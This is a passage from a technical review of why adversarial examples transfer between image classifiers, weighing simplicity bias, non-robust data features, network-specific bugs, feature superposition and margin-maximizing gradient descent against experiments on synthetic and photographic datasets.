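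A universal perturbation has to be larger than the margin, because it must move typical examples, not only the closest ones. On the linear coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1, so a fixed shift of −0.55 flips the predictions for about half of them and a shift of −1 flips them all. Neither shift changes the predictions for negative examples, so accuracy cannot fall below 50%. A 5-slab needs more cuts and is more vulnerable to this kind of perturbation. Each of its intervals is 0.24 wide, and a shift of 0.44 moves every interval except the last onto the next one, which belongs to the other class. The last interval holds one example in sixteen, so this shift would flip about 94% of all predictions if the network's boundaries lie in the middle of the gaps.

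Separate networks that rely on the same single feature would also share an insensitivity to changes in the other features. A network that ignores the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR gives the same answer when a truck replaces the car. Shah and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that networks can keep their answer after a change that alters the true class. A network that relies on one feature is also just as confident when all the features it ignores contradict that one.

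Shah and colleagues propose that extreme simplicity bias explains why universal perturbations transfer between networks. They do not report testing this by adding one network's perturbation to another's inputs and counting the errors. Transfer is therefore an inference from their results, though a safe one on LMS-5. Two networks that respond only to the linear coordinate have input gradients along the same axis, so the cosine between those gradients is close to 1, and an attack on one network should lose almost none of its effect on the other. Chang and colleagues later varied the simplicity bias of real image classifiers and measured transfer.

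### When several features are equally simple

The account also predicts that attacks should fail to transfer between networks that rely on different features. On MS-5, the dataset made up entirely of 5-slabs, separately trained networks came to depend on different coordinates. Shah and colleagues also used this dataset to test ensembles, which combine the predictions of several networks. With too little training data for any one network to do well, single networks reached about 75% accuracy on new examples. Ensembles of five and ten networks improved on this by about 15% and 20%. The networks had overfitted in different ways, so combining them averaged out some of the errors.

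They repeated the test with one noisy linear coordinate and several noiseless 7-slabs. For half of the examples, the linear coordinate did not distinguish the classes, so a network using only that coordinate could reach at most 75% accuracy. Every network relied on it anyway and scored about 75%. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75%, and the individual networks misclassified the same examples.

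The flat ensemble score does not by itself show that the networks share their errors. If each network had guessed independently in the ambiguous strip, a majority vote would have been no more accurate there than a single guess, and the ensemble would still have scored 75%. The direct comparison of errors is better evidence, and it fits Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the networks had learned essentially the same boundary. However, these were errors on ordinary test examples, not adversarial ones.

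The implication for transfer follows from the gradients. If one network relies on the third coordinate of MS-5 and another on the twentieth, their gradients are at right angles, and an attack on the first should do nothing to the second. Networks may also rely on several coordinates each. Suppose that two networks each pick m of the 50 coordinates at random, weight them equally and respond to them in the same way. On average they have m²/50 coordinates in common, and the cosine between their gradients is about

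(m²/50) / m = m/50

If each network uses five coordinates, the cosine is about 0.1, so an attack would keep about a tenth of its effect. The cosine is 1 when both networks use the one simplest coordinate, and also when both use all 50, so attacks would transfer completely in either case. Transfer therefore depends on whether the networks choose the same features, not on how few, although attacks would have to be about seven times larger when both networks use all 50 coordinates.

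Nobody appears to have run this comparison on MS-5 and LMS-5, although it would take little compute. If adversarial examples transferred well between networks on LMS-5 but poorly on MS-5, that would confirm the account on synthetic data. If they transferred well on both, that would mean networks share something other than a preference for the simplest feature.

### Universal perturbations on photographs

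Researchers have measured transfer directly on natural images. Shah and colleagues were referring to results such as those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who computed a perturbation for VGG-19 that also worked on five other networks. But a later comparison makes it harder to explain such results with a single simplest feature.

Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, compared universal perturbations with ordinary ones computed separately for each image. They worked mainly with ten broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They designed each perturbation to make a ResNet-18 predict one chosen class, and limited both kinds to the same Euclidean size. They then tested both kinds on a second ResNet-18, trained from different random weights, and on a VGG16, a network of another design. For a fair comparison, they counted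 only images on which the perturbation had fooled the original network. The ordinary perturbations transferred better to both networks for every class.

They also measured how much a new network could learn from each kind of perturbation. They picked a random class for each training image, added a perturbation towards that class, and labelled the image as that class, so the perturbation was the only link between image and label. New networks trained on these images classified unaltered photographs with 74.5% accuracy when the perturbations were ordinary and 23.2% when they were universal, compared with 10% for guessing. Park and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations use non-robust features, but much less than ordinary perturbations do.

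If all networks relied on one simplest feature of natural images, ordinary and universal perturbations should both attack it, as they would on LMS-5, and should transfer about equally well. Universal perturbations transfer less well, which means that much of the ordinary transfer between image classifiers must involve patterns that vary from image to image. The comparison is not quite clean, because an attack tailored to one image may push that image further past the original network's boundary, which would also help it cross the second network's boundary.

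The two studies of photographs are compatible because they defined success differently. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues counted any change of label, whereas Park and colleagues required the second network to predict the chosen class, which is harder. When enlarged, the universal perturbations in the later study contained recognizable patches, such as bird shapes, cat and dog heads, and outlines of cars. The patches that looked most like the target class had the strongest effect on the network, and the perturbations kept some of their effect when the researchers shifted them across the image. Such patches are not what a single simple feature would suggest, since a bird's shape is not obviously simple by any of the usual measures.

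### Adversarial training

If networks are fragile because they use too few features, training them against attacks might force them to use more. In adversarial training, each step uses examples that an attacker has altered to fool the current network. Shah and colleagues tested this on a dataset called AdvMS-(5,7), in which the simple features are the fragile ones. It has ten 5-slab coordinates with gaps of 0.1 and ten 7-slab coordinates with gaps of 0.3. A classifier that used all 20 coordinates could withstand Euclidean changes of up to about 0.62, compared with about 0.30 for one that used only the 5-slabs.

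The outcome depended on the size of the attacks during training. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units reached 100% accuracy under attacks of up to 0.1, but training failed at 0.2 and above, leaving accuracy at 50%. A network with 1,000 units per layer reached 100% under attacks of up to 0.25. Its training failed at 0.30 and above, and doubling its width did not help. Where training worked, the networks became robust by combining several 5-slabs, but they still made no use of the 7-slabs.

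Training failed when the 5-slabs stopped being enough, which suggests that the networks could not learn to use the 7-slabs even when robustness required it. But the narrower network failed at 0.2, where the 5-slabs would have been enough. Large attacks can evidently make training fail for reasons unrelated to which features a network needs, and Shah and colleagues attribute the failures to optimization difficulties. The wider network learned the 7-slabs perfectly from the same number of examples under ordinary training, so the amount of data was not the obstacle.

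An earlier version of this experiment, which the conference paper replaced, gave a less extreme result. On LMS-5, the accuracy of an ordinary network fell sharply once attacks exceeded 0.1, as the margin calculation predicts. An adversarially trained network kept 100% accuracy up to 0.5 by relying partly on the slabs, but its accuracy fell to 50% above 0.6. Adversarial training can therefore make a network use some complex features, at least when the simple feature is a single coordinate that cannot provide the required margin alone.

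On MNIST-CIFAR, Shah and colleagues trained three image classifiers against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3. These networks kept between 98.1% and 99.1% accuracy under such attacks, while networks trained in the usual way had almost none left. According to the paper, the robust networks still ignored the photographs. But the supporting table lists accuracies of about 50% under a label for randomized photographs, which would mean that the networks depended on them. The figures fit the paper's text only if the researchers randomized the digits instead.

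If the text is right, the fragile networks and the robust ones used the same simple feature, the digit, but read it differently. This causes some difficulty for the account, because reliance on the simplest feature cannot be the whole reason the ordinary networks were fragile. The result also explains why adversarial training did not lead the networks to use the photographs. The digit alone was enough to withstand the attacks, so nothing in the training objective rewarded using a second feature.

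### Objections from the reviewers

NeurIPS accepted the paper by Shah and colleagues in 2020 and published its reviews. The four reviewers largely accepted the experiments but disagreed about how broadly the conclusions applied. One found no real weaknesses. Two others objected that the paper made claims about neural networks in general based on constructed datasets.

One reviewer put this objection most sharply, arguing that a critic can always construct a dataset on which a given bias does harm. If networks were biased toward complex features, someone could build data in which the complex feature is the fragile one. Such a dataset shows that the bias exists and can matter, but not that it causes the weaknesses of networks trained on ordinary images. The same reviewer called the step from one possible cause to the actual cause a leap of faith. Another wrote that the paper overused the word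 "explains" and that its section on robustness was mostly speculation.

Shah and colleagues answered that they had modelled their datasets on findings about real networks, which often prefer surface cues such as texture or word patterns to shape or meaning. To defend the claim that digits are simpler than photographs, they noted that a linear classifier told the two digits apart with 99.9% accuracy, but cars from trucks with only 68.9%. They promised to say clearly that the results applied to the datasets they had built. The reviewer who had called the argument a leap of faith raised their score by a point but did not find the case for realism decisive. The reviewer who had objected to the word "explains" lowered their score by a point because the reply had not settled the matter.

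The area chair, who made the recommendation on the paper by Shah and colleagues, required similar changes. The chair considered it entirely unsupported that simplicity bias is the main reason for fragility, and required the paper to stop suggesting this. The chair also asked whether a feature in a natural image would be a pixel, a patch, or the output of a filter inside the network. Without an answer, nobody can say which feature of a photograph is simplest, so the prediction that networks will share it has no definite meaning. The section on robustness stayed in the main body, but the published version presents the extension to real image classifiers as a conjecture.

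The original tests all used many complex features, so the chair also asked what would happen with only two features in total, and whether larger starting weights would change the result. Shah and colleagues added both tests, and the bias remained. The chair also noticed how many input dimensions the proof of the theorem needed. With a step size of 1, the chair estimated more than e^6400, a number with about 2,780 digits. The revised theorem states the required step size, but its guarantee still does not cover any dataset of realistic size.

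Later theory partly answers the objection that the result holds only for one artificial dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) covers any data whose features are independent within each class. If a straight boundary can separate the classes on even one feature, a network with one hidden layer learns to rely almost exclusively on that feature, however many others would need a curved boundary. Independence is still a strong assumption. In a photograph of a swan, the white colour and the curved neck belong to the same object, and lighting or distance affects both.

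Shah and colleagues attribute the bias to standard training procedures such as stochastic gradient descent, but one reviewer suggested that the loss function might be responsible. The reviewer cited work by Jacobsen and colleagues in which a modified version of cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, led networks to learn more than the simplest solution. Shah and colleagues said they would test this loss on their datasets, but the published appendix has no such test.

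There is a plausible reason why cross-entropy could have this effect. Let z be the score that a network gives to the correct class in a two-class problem, where zero means undecided. The pull of an example on the weights is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^z)

The size of the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the score z, 1/(1 + e^z), is 0.5 when z is 0 and about 0.007 when z is 5. Once one feature has brought every example to a score of 5, the gradient available for learning a second feature is about 75 times smaller than at the start. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect as a product of training with cross-entropy. It shows that networks can be slow to learn some features that are present in the data, and proposes adding a penalty as a possible remedy.

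*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) also attributes reliance on the wrong feature to the loss, but for a reason that seems to contradict Shah and colleagues. It studies linear classifiers given one feature that always predicts the label and a shortcut, whose link with the label can change in new settings. Training with cross-entropy favours the boundary with the largest margin, and the paper proves that this preference makes the classifier depend more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature. By contrast, classifiers that give every training example the same score depend only on the perfect feature. Shah and colleagues think their networks' margins are too small, whereas here favouring a large margin causes the problem. The two results concern different data and classifiers, so both can be true, but a larger margin evidently does not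 always prevent reliance on the wrong feature.

Cross-entropy cannot be the only cause, because the theorem of Shah and colleagues uses the hinge loss. In its proof, the network favors the linear feature from the first step, when every example still contributes its full gradient. The choice of loss may still affect whether a network eventually learns the features it neglected early on.

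## The view that the data fix the shared weakness

The view that the data cause the shared weakness rests on a formal definition of non-robust features and on experiments in which Ilyas and colleagues altered the training images.

### Useful features and robust features

The definitions cover two classes, with the label y equal to 1 or −1. Each feature f is shifted and scaled so that its values have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

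E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E is the average over the data. A useful feature therefore tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. To define robustness, Ilyas and colleagues let an attacker pick the most damaging change δ for each image from a permitted set Δ. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

E[min over δ in Δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test but fails the second even with γ = 0, which means the attacker can make it point to the wrong class on average.

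A linear feature can be brittle because the images vary little in its direction. If f(x) is w·x plus a constant, an attacker who can move each image a Euclidean distance of up to ε can lower y·f(x) by ε‖w‖ on every image, which reduces the feature's usefulness by exactly ε‖w‖. Since f must have variance 1, ‖w‖ is the reciprocal of the images' standard deviation in the direction of w. If that standard deviation is 0.1, ‖w‖ is 10, and an ε of 0.05 reduces the usefulness by 0.5. If the standard deviation is 2, the same ε reduces it by only 0.025. A pattern that varies little across images can therefore predict the label as well as one that varies a lot, yet be far easier for an attacker to reverse.

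Ordinary training does not take a feature's robustness into account. In the simplest version, the classifier's score is a weighted sum of features and the loss is the average of −y times the score, so the loss depends on how useful each feature is but not on how robust it is.

Ilyas and colleagues also analyse two classes with Gaussian distributions, for which the most accurate classifier weights each independent coordinate by its class mean divided by its variance. If one coordinate has mean y and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.1, where y is the class label (+1 or −1), either coordinate alone gives 84% accuracy. The best classifier computes x₁ + 10x₂ and reaches 92%. An attacker who can move each input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.2 reduces that to about 50%, while a classifier that used only the first coordinate would still reach 79%.

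The classifier in this example uses the brittle coordinate because doing so raises accuracy by 8 points. Simplicity plays no part, since on either coordinate a single threshold separates the classes as well as any rule based on that coordinate can.

### Training on relabelled images

To find out whether real datasets contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They then altered each training image slightly so that the network assigned it to a chosen class, and relabeled the image with that class. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but its label might now be "cat". They trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered, correctly labeled photographs. They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad animal classes.

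The experiment used two kinds of new labels, random and shifted. With random labels, the visible content of an image is no help in predicting its label. With shifted labels, each class gets the label of the next class, so visible content predicts the training labels perfectly, but a network that relied on it would give wrong answers on the test and score close to zero.

| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
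|---|---|---|
| original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| altered, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| altered, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% or 11%. The networks had therefore learned something from the alterations that also holds in ordinary photographs.

The result with shifted labels is the stronger evidence, because an alteration can carry faint traces of robust features along with the brittle ones. Goh (2019) measured this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. The classifier reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the randomly labelled images, so robust features may account for a good part of the 63.3%. It reached 6.81%, worse than guessing, when trained on the images with shifted labels.

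Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which an adversarially trained network guided the alterations. Such a network depends less on brittle features, so training on its alterations should teach other networks little about those features. Networks trained on these images with shifted labels scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. With alterations from an ordinary network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

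In *Discussion and Author Responses*, their reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) take this last pair of figures to mean that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones. Whether they do depends on the attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, repeated the experiment with a smaller network and larger alterations. When he limited the Euclidean size of the alterations, new networks scored 33.2% on the true labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. When he limited the change to each pixel, they scored 23.7% and 40.4%, so they relied more on the visible content. Every version contained useful non-robust features, but the networks did not always rely on them more than on robust ones.

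Brittle features also show up outside everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label version of the experiment on five medical datasets. Accuracy reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays with two classes. They also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, accuracy was 88.55% with ordinary training and 76.08% with adversarial training. As in the Gaussian example, networks seem to use brittle features because they add accuracy. The comparison probably overstates how much they add, because adversarial training makes learning harder in other ways too.

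### Removing the brittle features

If the data are responsible, a dataset without brittle features should produce a robust network under ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tried to build one from the internal activity of an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until the robust network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the training image. The new image should carry the features that the robust network uses and no other information about the label.

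A network trained in the usual way on the new images classified 85.4% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 48.2% under attacks with a Euclidean size of 0.25 and 21.85% at 0.5. A network trained on the original photographs had accuracies of 4.49% and 0% under the same attacks. Both networks had the same architecture and were trained with gradient descent, so neither factor can make a network fragile regardless of its training data. Any preference for simplicity that gradient descent has was also present in both cases.

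Later tests make the success look smaller. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment with attacks that could change each pixel by only a set fraction of its full range. With a limit of 3/255, the network trained on the robust dataset kept 42.2% accuracy. With a limit of 8/255, it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. They then used the network trained on the robust dataset to build a second dataset by the same method. Its images looked like those that an ordinary network produces, which suggests that brittle features had returned. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a dataset alone does not determine its features, because a feature also depends on how a network processes the input.

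### Linking brittle features to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues used the relabelled images to test their explanation of transfer. They trained five architectures on the images they had altered against the ResNet-50 and given shifted labels. An architecture that scores well on real photographs after this training must be good at learning the brittle features that the ResNet-50 uses. If shared brittle features cause transfer, attacks on the ResNet-50 should transfer best to ordinary networks of the architectures that scored highest. They did, both when any error counted as a success and when the second network had to choose the attacker's target class.

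Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation has other possible explanations. An architecture that resembles a ResNet-50 might learn the ResNet-50's features more easily and also have similar gradients for reasons unrelated to the data. Still, the experiment shows that the two quantities are correlated, which would not be expected if adversarial examples were random errors of individual networks.

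### Why learn a brittle feature when a robust one would do?

The Gaussian example explains why classifiers use brittle features that add accuracy, but not why they use them when robust features already predict the label perfectly. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe such a dataset. It has two coordinates, and a classifier that ignores the second is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Training with standard losses still produces an accurate but fragile classifier, because the second coordinate also predicts the label.

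In their framework this happens because a classifier uses every useful feature. That is hard to reconcile with the synthetic experiments of Shah and colleagues, in which networks ignored 49 perfectly predictive coordinates. Usefulness alone doesn't determine which of several equally predictive features a network will use. The images with shifted labels raise the same problem, since the visible content and the alterations both fit the training labels, and which of them the networks relied on varied with the attack. Some property of the learner must determine which features it uses, and a preference for simple rules is one candidate.

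Engstrom and colleagues accept part of this. They write that they never meant to attribute adversarial examples purely to the dataset, and that perhaps only certain architectures can learn the features that cause them.

The training objective also matters, according to Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They used supervised networks, which learn from labels, to build datasets of robust and non-robust features. They then trained networks on these datasets by four methods. One was supervised, and the other three learned without labels by matching altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. Each method's score was the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on what the network had learned, divided by the accuracy after training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.791 for robust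 features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Attacks also hardly transferred between networks trained by different methods.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning method. They extracted the features from supervised networks, so the low scores may be partly due to other methods finding different non-robust features. Either way, networks trained on the same photographs can fail to share a weakness, which would be surprising if the data alone determined their weaknesses.

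### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran attacked the account from another side by constructing adversarial examples that contain no useful features. An ordinary attack on a network f moves the image in repeated small steps that lower f's loss for the target class. On the way it may pick up real signs of that class. An attack that turns a dog into a plane, for instance, may make the picture bluer because planes usually appear against the sky. To avoid this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks from different random starts and gave the attack a second goal:

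minimize L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The altered image must fool f while the other ten networks still classify it correctly. Changing how blue the image is would affect all of them, so the attack has to exploit something specific to f.

| Limit on the attack | Method | Fools f | Fools a new network | Test accuracy after training on the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
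| each pixel, 8/255 | ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| each pixel, 8/255 | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% |
| Euclidean, 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% |

The method guarantees only that the ten networks in the attack resist it, but newly trained networks resisted it too. The last column comes from the relabelling experiment with shifted labels. In that experiment, networks trained on the new examples learned the visible content and scored above 70% on the shifted labels, but they learned nothing about real photographs.

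Nakkiran calls such examples bugs, and he showed that they can arise from data with no brittle features. He generated images that were all black (−1) or all white (1), added a little noise to each pixel, and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can tell the two kinds apart even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. He then trained a network on 10,000 such images. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, an attacker could change its answer on almost every test image by moving the pixels by 0.01. To fit the mislabelled images, the network had to change its answer over very short distances.

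He also objected that the definition of a non-robust feature is vacuous. A feature's usefulness is averaged over real images only, so one can take any robust feature and change its values at points close to the real images, which an attacker can reach but the average doesn't include. The new feature is equally useful but not robust, so every dataset with a robust feature also has a non-robust one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their definition includes some artificial features, but they answer that the relabelling experiments would have failed if networks were using only those.

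The counterexample does little to weaken the data account of shared weakness. Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that useful brittle features are one source of adversarial examples, and adversarial examples without such features do not transfer to other networks. Engstrom and colleagues add that Nakkiran's dataset falls on the trend line of their own transfer experiment, with very low transfer and very low test accuracy.

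### How many adversarial examples are bugs?

Nakkiran had to search for his bugs deliberately. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary attacks produce them. For each attacked network they trained four more from different random starts and averaged their outputs. They then compared this averaged output F on the original image x and on the adversarial version x′:

score = JS(F(x), F(x′)) / average JS between ordinary images of the two classes

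JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of predicted probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. A score near 0 means the attack barely changed the other networks' predictions. A score of 1 means their predictions for the two images differ as much as their predictions for ordinary images of the original class and the target class. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, counting only attacks that succeeded against it.

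| Largest change to a pixel | Accuracy left | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | Below 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 23.1% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 14.3% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.3% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks fooled only the network they targeted, while almost all of the largest also fooled other networks. Crawford and colleagues infer that exploiting bugs usually takes smaller changes than exploiting data features, and that attacks switch to data features once the size limit allows it. The same pattern appeared at larger sizes in an adversarially trained network, where the share of scores below 0.10 fell from 42.8% at 5/255 to 3.5% at 32/255.

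The small size of the attacks could explain part of this trend. Even an attack along a direction that all five networks share would barely affect the other four if it were small enough, because it might carry the image only just past the first network's boundary. In the first transfer experiments, by Szegedy and colleagues, attacks transferred much more often when the changes to the image were enlarged. A low score for a very small attack is therefore weak evidence of a separate mechanism.

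Two further tests give better evidence that the mechanism is separate. In the first, Crawford and colleagues took adversarial examples with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes they had used in training. Training with these changes teaches a network to use features that survive them. Afterwards, 95.1% of ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's target label. Only 3.9% of the examples made by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7% went back to the original image's label. Both groups had the same limit, so perturbation size cannot explain the difference.

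The second test examined how the loss for the target class changes near an adversarial example. Around examples with a high score, the loss changed about as gradually as it does around ordinary photographs. Around bugs, it rose steeply in every direction. Crawford and colleagues then tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It reduced the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at size 1/255, and from 14.5% to 3.8% at 5/255. But the average Euclidean change needed to manipulate the features that networks share stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. The method therefore appears to remove bugs without reducing the shared weakness.

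The score depends on the assumption that networks with different random starts learn the same features. Crawford and colleagues cite earlier findings that such networks reach similar decision boundaries, but they warn that the assumption may fail for some architectures and datasets. It would fail on the synthetic MS-5 data, where networks learned to depend on different coordinates, and an attack on a good feature would then count as a bug. All five networks also share an architecture and a training procedure, so a flaw that these produce every time would count as a feature of the data. The score is useful for separating shared adversarial examples from unshared ones, but it cannot show that the shared ones come from the data.

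### Overlapping features inside the network

The accounts so far say little about what two networks have in common internally. One proposal starts from superposition, the representation of more features than a layer has dimensions. Each feature is a direction in the layer's space, and a space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles. If a layer holds more features than that, some must overlap. Suppose the layer's activity is the sum of aᵢvᵢ, where vᵢ is the unit direction of feature i and aᵢ is its strength. Reading off feature j then gives

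vⱼ·h = aⱼ + sum over i ≠ j of aᵢ(vⱼ·vᵢ)

The last term, interference, stays small on ordinary inputs if few features are active at once, but an attacker can slightly activate many features so that their interference adds up.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that the vulnerability of small artificial networks rose and fell with the number of features per dimension. It noted that superposition could arguably predict transfer, but was cautious about its importance in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that adversarial training reduced superposition in such networks, so the relation runs both ways. Nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in a real network, so in an image classifier they could observe only the effect of adversarial training on superposition, which they measured indirectly. They also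 suggest that new networks can learn from the alterations in the relabelling experiments because the alterations consist of overlapping combinations of useful features.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out how overlap could produce transfer. Their synthetic task divides the input into k groups of numbers, one for each class, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. The network squeezes the input x into m dimensions, fewer than the number of classes, and then computes a score for each class:

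h = Wₑx  and  score of class c = w_c·h

Suppose an attacker wants class t to overtake the correct class s. A change δ to the input moves h by Wₑδ, so the gap between the two scores changes by

(w_t − w_s)·Wₑδ = δ·Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

For a fixed Euclidean size, this is largest when δ points along the second vector, so the best attack is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

In trained networks, an input of class i enters the layer along a direction vᵢ that nearly matches the direction wᵢ from which the network reads that class. The attack therefore changes each input in proportion to wᵢ·(w_t − w_s), which measures how much more class i overlaps with class t than with class s.

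Stevinson and colleagues use an example with three classes in two dimensions to distinguish overlap from mere compression. Class 1 points along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). If class 3 points along (1, 1)/√2, the best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the three inputs in the proportions −1, 1 and 0. If class 3 points along (1, −1)/√2 instead, the proportions are −1, 1 and −√2, so the input for class 3 changes most, although class 3 is neither the source nor the target of the attack. The cosine between the two attacks is about 0.71, so by the formula for transfer between networks, an attack made for one arrangement would keep about 71% of its effect on the other.

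Rotating all the feature directions together doesn't change how much they overlap. So two networks can have quite different weights and still be vulnerable to the same attacks, if their feature arrangements differ only by a rotation.

Attacks found by the standard iterative method closely matched the direction the formula predicts, with cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. Some agreement is expected, because the formula gives the gradient of the score gap and the attack follows a closely related gradient. Removing the overlap was a harder test. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network gave each class its own direction at right angles to the rest, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With the layer fixed at two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with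 two classes to 11.1% with eight.

### What correlated data do to transfer

Stevinson and colleagues then varied only the statistics of the training data. They expected a network to place features at right angles if they are often active together, because overlap between those features would do the most harm. Correlations in the data should therefore limit which arrangements work well. For each of three conditions, they trained ten networks from different random starts and tested attacks on all 45 pairs.

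When the inputs were independent, many arrangements worked equally well, and the random initialization determined which one each network learned. Only 5% of attacks transferred. In the second condition, each input had a partner in another class that was active whenever it was. This fixed the angle within each pair of inputs and little else, and 33% of attacks transferred. The rate varied widely between pairs of networks, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. In the third condition, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. Nearly all the networks arranged the classes in the same order, and 98% of attacks transferred.

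This is the clearest demonstration that data can determine whether networks share a weakness, since the architecture and the training method never changed. No class was simpler than another, so a shared preference for the simplest feature cannot explain the 98%. But the data did not contain the weakness in the way Ilyas and colleagues describe, because the same task was free of adversarial examples when the layer was wide enough. Compression made the networks fragile, and the correlations determined whether they were fragile in the same way.

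Stevinson and colleagues measured transfer and varied the correlations only in these synthetic networks. With image classifiers, they tested two other predictions. They inserted a narrow layer before the final scores and checked whether overlap in that layer predicted which classes' scores an attack would raise or lower. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The overlaps also agreed closely across random starts, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, ended up close together every time.

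That agreement disappeared when they started from a network already trained on millions of other photographs. It classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and the arrangement of the ten classes varied randomly between runs. If overlap in the final layer determined transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between such networks, but Stevinson and colleagues do not report testing this.

Another measurement by Stevinson and colleagues limits how much of the fragility the final layer can explain. Image classifiers with a two-dimensional layer kept 11.5% accuracy under small attacks, and those with a ten-dimensional layer kept 13.8%. Giving every class its own dimension therefore made almost no difference, although it had removed adversarial examples completely in the synthetic task. They claim only that superposition is sufficient for fragility, not that it is necessary. Overlap in earlier layers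 could still contribute to fragility in image classifiers, but testing that requires knowing which features those layers represent.

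## The view that gradient descent blends features

In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, adversarial examples disappeared once the hidden layer had a dimension for every class. A separate line of theory studies networks that already have enough dimensions. It uses data that a robust network could classify accurately, and shows that gradient descent still produces a fragile one.

### Small weights do not mean distant boundaries

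Vardi and colleagues start from an earlier theorem about where training ends up. Suppose that gradient descent with infinitely small steps minimizes the logistic loss, and at some point the loss is low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on the direction of the weights converges, as it does for a linear classifier, and the limit satisfies the first-order conditions for solving this problem:

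minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

Here θ contains all the network's weights, f(x) is its output, and yᵢ is the label, 1 or −1. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The best solution satisfies them, but worse solutions can too.

This margin problem favours small weights rather than distant boundaries, and Vardi and colleagues give an example of how much the two can differ. There are d training points, half in each class, and each lies on its own coordinate axis at distance √d from the origin. Two networks each have one hidden unit per training point, aimed at that point. In the first network, every unit has a bias term (a constant added to its weighted sum) of −1, which keeps the unit switched off unless the input is close to the unit's own point. The second network has no bias terms and input weights half as large. Both networks score every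 training point at exactly 1 or −1.

With d = 10,000, no change smaller than 50 can flip a label in the first network, because such a change affects only one unit. In the second network, a change of about 2.8 can turn a score of 1 into −1. Every unit aimed at the opposite class is close to switching on, so a small change can activate all 5,000 of them slightly, and their combined effect is large.

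The margin problem nevertheless favours the second network, whose squared weights sum to 10,001, against 20,004 for the first. Half of the first network's total comes from the bias terms that make it robust. A third network produces the same scores with a total of 3. It has only two hidden units, each aimed along the sum of one class's training points, and a change slightly larger than 1 flips its labels. Keeping weights small therefore encourages sharing one unit among many points, which the later papers call averaging.

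The theorem covers every network that satisfies the KKT conditions, so it doesn't depend on comparing hand-built examples. Under these conditions, each hidden unit's input weights are a weighted sum of training inputs. This is why one change, the signed sum of the training inputs, defeats all of these networks. Let z be a multiple of that sum:

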